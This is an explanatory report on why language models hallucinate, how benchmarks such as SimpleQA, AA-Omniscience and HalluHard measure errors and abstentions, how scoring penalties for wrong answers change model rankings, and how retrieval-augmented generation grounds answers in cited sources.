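# Reducing hallucination, calibrating confidence and prompting for counterarguments in language models: what the techniques achieve

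## What a hallucination is and why models produce them

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people use them to answer questions, summarise documents and write code. The models get a great deal right, but they also make false statements as fluently and confidently as true ones. Researchers call this failure hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives a typical example. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of Adam Tauman Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai works at OpenAI, and the chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

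Developers have many ways to make hallucinations less common. Which ones help depends on what caused the false answer, which in turn depends on how the model was built.

### How developers make a language model

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run an enormous body of text through a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability next time. This reduces cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual token. No labels mark sentences as true or false. The result is a base model, which continues any text plausibly. After a question, it may write an answer or more questions.

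Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. People write sample answers and compare pairs of answers, and developers use both as feedback. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage reduces hallucination, but less than it could, because most of the tests developers use to judge their models give a lucky guess a higher score than an admission of ignorance.

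A trained model has only its parameters and the text it is given. That text includes the prompt, which the user writes, and often a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company running the service places before the user's words, usually out of the user's sight ("answer only from the attached manual"). Instructions in either place make some answers more likely, but they do not supply missing knowledge, and the model may not follow them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

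Each of those dates is a hallucination, meaning a plausible, confidently stated claim that is false or that the cited source does not support. A true sentence is therefore also a hallucination if it cites a report that does not contain it. Abstention means declining to answer instead of guessing, and "I don't know his birthday" would have been an example. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims are right. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about eighty of them.

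Institutional deception differs from hallucination because the falsehood starts with an organisation, not the model. An organisation deceives when it creates or maintains a false belief through false statements, selection, omission or control of the record. For example, a drug company might publish the three trials in which its drug worked and withhold the four in which it failed. A model's accurate summary of the published trials would then mislead readers, even though the model invented nothing.

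### Four ways to arrive at a false answer

Sometimes the model never learned the fact. If no training document gives a person's date of birth, no prompt can retrieve it from the model's parameters.

Sometimes a model has learned a fact but fails to retrieve it. Researchers have only recently measured how common this is. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the original passage leading up to it. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without the passage. Two of these reversed the direction of the question, for example asking "who first played at the Boardwalk club?" instead of "where did Oasis play their first show?" A group of leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro (both from 2025),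 had stored 95–98% of the facts. Yet these models failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly, and still failed on 11–12% when they could write out their reasoning first.

The gap between what a model had stored and what it could directly recall was widest for obscure material. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and could directly recall 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, it had stored 99.5% and could directly recall 84.6% of those. When models reasoned before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and only 5–20% of those they had not stored. Extra computation therefore helps mainly with facts the model has already stored. The test was strict, because a model that failed any one of the four questions counted as not knowing the fact. Developers probably favour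 text like Wikipedia in training, so the share of facts never learned is presumably much larger for obituaries or council minutes.

A model can also misread a source in its prompt. For example, it might summarize a contract with a sixty-day notice period and give the period as thirty days. Researchers call errors that contradict the prompt "intrinsic" hallucinations. As an example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten independent trials. The model received the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

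Lastly, a model may faithfully repeat a false claim from a document the user supplied or from its training data. Base models copy errors in their training data, and post-training removes some of these, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Most techniques for reducing hallucination address the first three failures. Retrieval supplies facts the model lacks, reasoning helps it recall what it has stored, and a checking step compares the answer with the source. That check doesn't catch errors copied from the source, because the answer still matches it.

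### Why pretraining produces errors even from true text

False training text leads to false output, but a base model will produce errors even if every document in its training data is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues prove this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). They reduce the problem of generating text to one of classifying it, for which learning theory already has many results.

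Take all plausible texts and split them into the valid ones, V, and the errors, E. An honest "I don't know" belongs to V. Now set a quiz in which half the items come from the training data, and are therefore valid, while the other half are errors picked at random. For each item the task is to say whether it is valid. Any language model can sit this quiz, because it assigns a probability to every text. The rule is to accept a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and to reject it otherwise. The theorem ties the model's mistakes on the quiz to the mistakes in what it writes:

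error rate of generated text ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

When the last two terms are small, the generative error rate is at least about twice the misclassification rate. A model that misjudged a tenth of the quiz would write errors at least about a fifth of the time.

The factor of two comes from how the quiz weights its items. Each individual error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz. If the rule wrongly accepts that error, the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than double its share of the quiz. The rule can also wrongly reject valid texts, and the calibration assumption covers this case. A calibrated model produces texts from the rejected region about as often as they appear in the training data, but it gives each valid text there very little probability, so errors must make up the rest of its output from that region.

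Of the two subtracted terms, |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A birthday, for example, has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones. The other term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model's output falls among the accepted texts and how often the training data does. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes δ small almost automatically. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling their probabilities by a single factor would lower the cross-entropy, so training is not finished while that gain remains. This is a weak form of calibration (a model that gave every text the same probability would also have δ = 0), and it concerns base models. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, reprinted in the 2025 preprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement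 learning and worse calibration after it.

The theorem leaves the question of what makes the quiz hard. Spelling follows regularities, so a good model can tell valid from invalid spelling and rarely misspells. Birthdays follow no such regularities. OpenAI compares the problem to training an image classifier to recognise a pet's birthday from its photograph, a task that more photographs of other pets would not make easier.

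### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues estimate a minimum hallucination rate for facts that follow no pattern. A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

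The bound applies even to a model that remembers every training fact perfectly, so it does not depend on models forgetting facts they saw only once. Those facts matter because they indicate how many facts are missing from the data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If twenty of a birdwatcher's last hundred sightings were of species she saw only once, there is about a one-in-five chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on her list. Similarly, a training set in which many birthdays appear only once implies that many other birthdays are missing from it.

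A model can do no better than chance on questions whose answers were missing from its training data. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by noting that nothing in the training data depends on those answers, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. A model could avoid errors by always saying "I don't know", but a calibrated model abstains only about as often as its training text does.

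The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is the singleton rate minus three corrections: 2/|E|, where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question; (35 + 6 ln N)/√N; and δ. The second correction can be significant. With a million training examples it is about 12 percentage points, which reduces the 20% in the birthday example to a guaranteed minimum error rate of about 8%. With a hundred million it is about 1.5 points, and the guaranteed minimum is close to 18%. The supplement also gives an example of a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate, so a bound of this kind can't be much tighter.

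Its assumptions are restrictive. The answers must be arbitrary, meaning random and independent of one another. Each answer must have only one wording, the training data must contain no errors, and users' questions must resemble those in the data. Kalai and colleagues expect violations of the last three assumptions to raise the error rate. The model must also be calibrated, but post-training often breaks calibration, which can lower the error rate.

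Most capital cities appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is near zero and the bound is uninformative for them. The theorem is consistent with models seldom getting a capital wrong, but it doesn't predict this.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relation in controlled simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. They also deliberately made the model markedly worse calibrated by giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the corpus, which in some cases halved its hallucinations. This is consistent with the δ term, though a simulation with a few thousand examples may not behave like a commercial model.

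### Why models invent references

Scholarly references are an apparent counterexample, because models are notorious for inventing them even though Kalai and colleagues accept that the singleton rate for references should be low. Authors want people to find their work, so a book or article tends to appear in many places, such as a personal page, a CV and other papers' bibliographies.

Error rates above a lower bound do not contradict it, but something else must be producing these errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor models could be the cause. A neural network stores publication titles less reliably than a database filled from the same text would. In learning theory, this is a familiar cause of misclassification, where the family of models in use represents the concept badly however much data it gets. Their clearest illustration is the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted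 each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", such a model uses only "out of" both times. It makes the same prediction for both, though one should continue with "her mind" and the other with "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time over the two sentences.

This remains a suggestion for references, and the *Nature* article reports no experiment on it. The recall failures that Calderon and colleagues measured give it some indirect support, since they too involve facts that a model had stored but could not reliably produce. But their study tested encyclopedia facts, and a reference is harder because the authors, title, journal and year must all be correct.

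### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Some researchers have concluded that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. The best-known proof, in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024), adapts Georg Cantor's diagonal argument. It uses a table with one row for every possible model, at every stage of its training, and one column for every possible question. The proof defines the correct answers so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's reply, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on down the diagonal. Every model is then wrong on at least one question. If the correct answer to question n differs from the replies of models 1 through n, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions. More data, more parameters or a better prompt can't prevent this, because the resulting model is also a row in the table.

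The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. It shows that for any model there is some possible set of truths about which it will hallucinate, but it shows little about how often a model will err on questions people ask. Infinitely many errors can still be extremely rare. A model that failed only on questions longer than a million words would fail infinitely often, but nobody would notice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) strengthens the theorem of Xu and colleagues by giving a single set of truths about which every model hallucinates infinitely often, yet its title still states that hallucinations can be made negligible. Xu and colleagues exempt systems that draw on outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine, and concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

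Kalai and colleagues base their reply on that last point, arguing in the 2025 preprint that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that combines a fixed list of questions and answers with a calculator, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. Their theorem implies that such a system must be badly calibrated as measured by δ, but they see no harm in this because they regard this kind of calibration as a by-product of pretraining that users don't need.

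The two positions are compatible because Xu and colleagues consider a model that must eventually answer some question outside its training data, while Kalai and colleagues consider one that is free to refuse. They still disagree about how much usefulness a model loses by refusing. The list with a calculator is never wrong because it answers almost nothing. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and by Kalavasis and colleagues, which finds that for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

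A useful assistant has to fall somewhere between those extremes, so it needs a way to tell which questions it can answer. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than knowing the answers. In its example, a small model with no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is. Large models have to make that estimate for most of the questions they are asked.

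## Measuring errors, guesses and admissions of not knowing

A model can respond to a factual question in three ways: answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain. Most tests report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which treats wrong answers and abstentions alike. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on 63.2%. Accuracy therefore ranks o4-mini higher, even though it gave 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions and only about five more correct ones.

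### Why accuracy rewards guessing

If a wrong answer and an abstention both score zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Even a random guess at a birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, beats abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for every test that marks answers simply right or wrong, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer. Developers choose training data, algorithms and finished models partly by test scores, so a model that guesses has an advantage in each choice.

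Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten influential benchmarks from popular leaderboards in 2025 and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for admitting ignorance. WildBench uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. They are instructed to give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding one more hallucination test would change little while the main tests keep rewarding guesses.

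One of the ten, Humanity's Last Exam, also collects models' stated confidence and reports a calibration error. Kalai and colleagues point out that this error doesn't measure how often models give false answers. A model that got every question wrong and reported 0% confidence each time would have no calibration error. If it got every question right but still reported 0% confidence, it would have the worst possible calibration error without ever hallucinating.

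### The threshold rule

The usual remedy, familiar from school exams, is to subtract marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, and suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The expected score for answering is then

p − L(1 − p)

Answering is worthwhile when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than the correctness threshold, t = L/(1 + L). Solving for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t).

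With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3, so a wrong answer loses three marks. A model that is 80% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2. A model that is 70% sure should abstain, because its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

The examiner can get the same behaviour without negative marks by giving partial credit for abstaining. With a threshold of 0.75, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75. The expected score for answering is then the probability of being right, so answering beats abstaining only if that probability is above 0.75.

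| Threshold t | Penalty L | Right answers needed to offset one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

The last column is the easiest way to choose a threshold. No single penalty suits every use, because a wrong guess at what an acronym stands for does little harm, while a wrong figure for how many people a lift can carry could kill someone. Developers have not settled on one penalty. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but attach no numbers. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (the report published with the model), Anthropic uses a "net score" of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, which implies a threshold of 50%.

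### Telling the model how it will be scored

If a test penalises errors but the prompt doesn't state the penalty, the model can't adjust its caution to match. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which each question states how errors and abstentions are scored. For example, the prompt might say that abstaining earns 75% credit.

They tested whether such questions would encourage a developer to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination, in this case a consistency check. In February 2026 they put the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all at default settings. For the check, each model answered every question twice, independently, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it returned "I don't know".

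Each table cell gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it. With a penalty of 0, the score equals accuracy.

| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
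| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, however, the check raises GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. That score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so GPT-5 answered about 44% of the questions wrongly without the check and about 14% with it. The check therefore removed about 30 wrong answers per hundred questions and lost 7 right ones. With a penalty of 3, GPT-5 would have scored about −0.8 without the check and about 0 with it. Claude Opus 4.5 gained less because it already abstained on about a third of the questions. Its wrong answers fell from about 30% to about 20%.

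With the rubric stated, the check raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). At a penalty of 0, the gains were only one or two hundredths and came from a different procedure. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. This removes the conflict with accuracy, but it means the gains across all penalties come from two techniques, not one.

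Even without the check, stating the rubric at a penalty of 1 raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22, about as much as the check did on its own. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to make its best guess, so caution had accounted for some of its apparent ignorance. The same instruction reversed the order of the two smaller models, with GPT-5-mini at 21.8% and o4-mini at 20.2%.

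The models still answered too often. In all but one case they abstained more as the stated threshold went up, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering nothing.

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. Tests without a stated rubric are therefore closer to ordinary use, and they can also show whether a model judges for itself how serious a mistake would be. The open-rubric results are more relevant to an organisation running its own service, because it can write a threshold into the system prompt. The experiment covers only short questions with a single answer, and its three categories have no place for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1847". The check also needs three calls to the model instead of one.

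### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models, has built a knowledge test that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and the natural sciences, engineering and mathematics. Models have no search or other tools, so the test measures what they can recall from their parameters. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. It states that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer, but doesn't specify how much better.

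A software agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then rewrites or removes the ambiguous ones. For example, it replaced "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" with a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another language model grades the answers. One question is about the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. The grader marks "25" as partly correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the tested model isn't certain without checking a source as not attempted.

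Two of the resulting figures need to be kept apart:

Omniscience Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and uses a penalty of 1, so it rewards answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

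Readers can easily mistake the hallucination rate of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, for the share of all questions it answered wrongly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports an accuracy of 57%, then the highest of any model, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that GPT-5.5 did not get right. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly (0.86 × 43), and its index was about 20 (57 − 37). It gave partly right answers or no answer to the other 6%. Its hallucination rate is still a weakness compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

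A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that the answers a model gives are likely to be right. In the launch results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lower hallucination rates, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%. It therefore answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, and more than half of its definite answers were false. GPT-5.5 had a far higher hallucination rate, but about four in ten of its definite answers were false. To decide whether to trust an answer, a reader needs to know the share of given answers that are wrong, which neither the index nor the hallucination rate gives directly.

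The rate can also get worse when a model learns more. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 errors out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 10 of the questions it abstained on, it gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 20. The rate rises to 20/40, or 50%, although the model makes no more errors than before.

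At the other extreme, a model that refused every question would have a hallucination rate of 0% and an index of 0. At launch in November 2025, that would have placed it fourth of 36 models, since only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, 4.8, with 36% accuracy. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were more accurate, at 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that are hard for leading models, so these rates don't predict how often a chatbot will be wrong about everyday matters.

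### The standings in late 2026

Scores have risen a long way since then. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that most models could already answer, so most models score lower on it than on the old version. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, as of 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the index with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy at 68%, and Claude Opus 5.5 reached 66% in its second-highest reasoning setting. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%.

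Press reports have mixed up these results. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives Carbon a figure that closely matches Argon's. Voss cites an update of 7 November, so a later change is possible, but it is more likely that Voss confused the two Gemini models. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate because it scored 54 on the index, but the index measures knowledge as well as errors, and Argon had a lower hallucination rate.

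Carbon's published index of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1's accuracy of 68% and index of 46 imply that it answered about 22% wrongly. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. With no penalty, Fable leads by 68 to 59. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Carbon leads by 54 to 46, and with a penalty of 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2. The order changes at a penalty of roughly 0.5, so Fable is the better choice only for someone willing to act on an answer with about a one-in-three chance of being right. This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if told the penalty, but the open-rubric experiment suggests that both might.

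Carbon and Argon were available only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them, but they show that a knowledgeable model can now have a low hallucination rate. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reports that xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% in March 2026. Argon's 4% comes from a different set of questions, so the two rates can't be compared exactly, but that difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes Argon's rise in its overall ranking to lower hallucination and better performance on agentic tasks.

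That ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, now gives developers some reason to care about abstention. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the overall score and the hallucination rate another 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for a headline measure that penalizes wrong answers, although most of the index still comes from tests of whether a model completes its task.

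### Developers' own figures

Developers also test factual accuracy themselves, often on material that outsiders can't obtain. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. The Latvian news site bb.lv reports the system card's results in *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026). GPT-5.5's individual claims were correct 23% more often than GPT-5.4's, and factual errors in its answers fell by 3%.

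Real conversations are a better guide to everyday use than questions about coal coke, but relative figures don't show how often the model is wrong. "Correct 23% more often" could describe a rise from 40% to 49% or from 75% to 92%. Longer answers with more claims could explain some of the contrast between the 23% and 3% figures, since each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. OpenAI warns that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT's traffic, because it consists of conversations that had already gone wrong.

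### Asking the same question again

All the scores so far come from asking each question once or averaging over attempts. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next. A benchmark average can stay stable while this happens, because new errors on some questions offset improvements on others.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a study published in October 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. For this first report, they graded by hand the replies to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They compared the replies with their own reference answers and scored them on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty,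 timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central false claims associated with the most sensitive topics. But some presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. The graders also found a handful of clear consistency failures, including a chatbot that stopped giving a coherent answer. With 22 questions, the study is better at revealing kinds of failure than at estimating how common they are. A test like SimpleQA would also miss several of these failures, because an answer about school rules can be correct for England and still mislead a parent in Scotland.

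Google DeepMind's benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, tests reliability on much easier material. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes 544 elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic capabilities. In one, the model has to list the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. The benchmark measures whether a model solves such tasks, and slight variations on them, every time.

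Google released the exam on 24 November 2026. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports the first results. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering correctly on every attempt for 92.4% of the groups of related questions. GPT-6.2 Sol came second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third. When a single success was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

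Together, those figures show that the remaining errors are mostly lapses. GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least once on 7.6% of the groups but failed every time on at most 0.7%, so it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on the rest of that 7.6%. Small failure rates add up quickly over repeated attempts. A model with a 99% chance of being right on each independent attempt gets ten in a row right only about 90% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster on particular questions, so reversing this calculation would not give GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate per attempt.

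The exam covers about eighteen models at particular reasoning settings, and Rojas notes that scores depend on how much computation a model uses for each answer. Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If it adds these to the exam, later scores won't be directly comparable with earlier ones.

### Choosing a measure

For short factual questions, it is most useful to count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. Readers can then calculate a score using whatever penalty for wrong answers suits their use. The test questions should resemble the ones the model will face, and some should have no available answer, to test whether the model abstains on them. Small tests also give imprecise error rates. Ten wrong answers in 200 questions give an error rate of 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%, so a difference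 of two points between two models on such a test means very little.

A long answer can be partly right, so errors should be counted per claim. However, per-claim figures can make long answers look more reliable than they are. If each of twenty claims has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, about a third of the answers contain at least one error. It is therefore also worth reporting the share of answers with no error, and the share of necessary points that each answer covers, since a model can improve its per-claim accuracy by saying less. Long answers remain much harder for models than the best short-answer scores suggest. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 30% of cases on HalluHard, a benchmark of three-turn conversations, even with web search.

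When many people will ask the same thing, as with a benefits helpline or a company's returns policy, testers should ask each question several times in different wordings and pass the model on it only if every answer is correct. Consistent answers can still be wrong, because a model can give the same outdated benefit rate every time. Running all the repeats in one afternoon measures random variation. Spreading them over weeks, as Full Fact did, also catches answers that change because the provider has updated the model, and answers that stay the same after the rules have changed.

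## Answering from retrieved sources

Retrieval means searching a collection of documents, such as the open web or a company's files, and placing the relevant passages in the prompt so that the model can answer from them as well as from its parameters. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It can supply facts that the training data lacked and rules that changed after training ended, and it gives readers a source to check.

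### From question to citation

Suppose an employee asks his company's AI assistant, "My baby is due in May and I work part-time. How long can I take off?" The answer is in the staff handbook.

The system first needs a search query, which can be the employee's own words or the model's rewrite of them. Rewriting helps here because the handbook's term is "parental leave", which he never used. But rewriting can also drop details. A query for "parental leave entitlement" leaves out the part-time condition and will mostly find the rules for full-time staff.

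The search can work by keywords or by meaning. Keyword search is good at finding exact names and section numbers. Search by meaning uses an embedding model, a program that converts each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so "time off for a baby" can match "parental leave". Neither method reliably ranks current documents above outdated ones, so the 2023 edition of a handbook may rank above the 2026 edition. On the open web, a search may also return pages that someone planted to mislead.

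Whole documents are often too long to give the model, so the system selects passages. Shorter passages leave room for more sources but can separate a rule from its exceptions. If the handbook gives twelve weeks on one page and reduces this to eight for part-time staff on the next, a system that selects only the first page will probably give part-time staff the wrong answer, even though the passage is accurate.

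The system then adds the passages to the prompt, using the order and labels its designers chose. If the labels leave out titles and dates, the model can't distinguish between two editions of the handbook and may combine them.

When the model writes the answer, it can use only the retrieved passages or add information from its training data. Most companies' handbooks are similar, so if the passages leave out a detail, the model may fill it in with a typical policy, even when the system prompt forbids this. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a public ranking that the company Vectara has used to track this kind of error since 2023.

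Lastly, the system adds citations. The model can cite a source for each sentence as it writes, or a separate program can look for passages that resemble the finished sentences. The second method can easily attach a passage on the same subject that doesn't contain the claim.

A citation fails at reference grounding if the source does not exist or the citation describes it incorrectly, and at content grounding if the source does not support the claim.

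### How often cited claims hold up

Retrieval works very well on thoroughly documented subjects. OpenAI tested its GPT-5-era models on FActScore, which splits long answers into single facts and checks each one. The lowest error rate of any model was 3.7% without browsing and 1.0% with it.

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from harder material. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each of the tested model's first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text for factual claims.

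The system that judges the answers also uses retrieval. One model extracts claims that have a citation, and another plans searches for evidence. Each search returns five sources, and the planner stops when it has enough evidence or has searched five times. In each round the system can open about two web pages and one PDF. It then keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words, and a judging model compares the claim with them. An earlier judge called SAFE used only the snippets on the search results page, so it could reject a true claim because the evidence was in a table or footnote that the snippets left out.

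To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked up to five claims per answer. In coding, where models seldom cite sources, they used all 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any invented package, import or function. The table gives percentages, and its average combines the per-claim rates for the first three fields with the per-answer rate for coding.

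| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | Off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | On | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but almost all of the reduction came from research and medicine. Its rate in coding rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's in law, though both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The benchmark's website, *HalluHard*, gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2.

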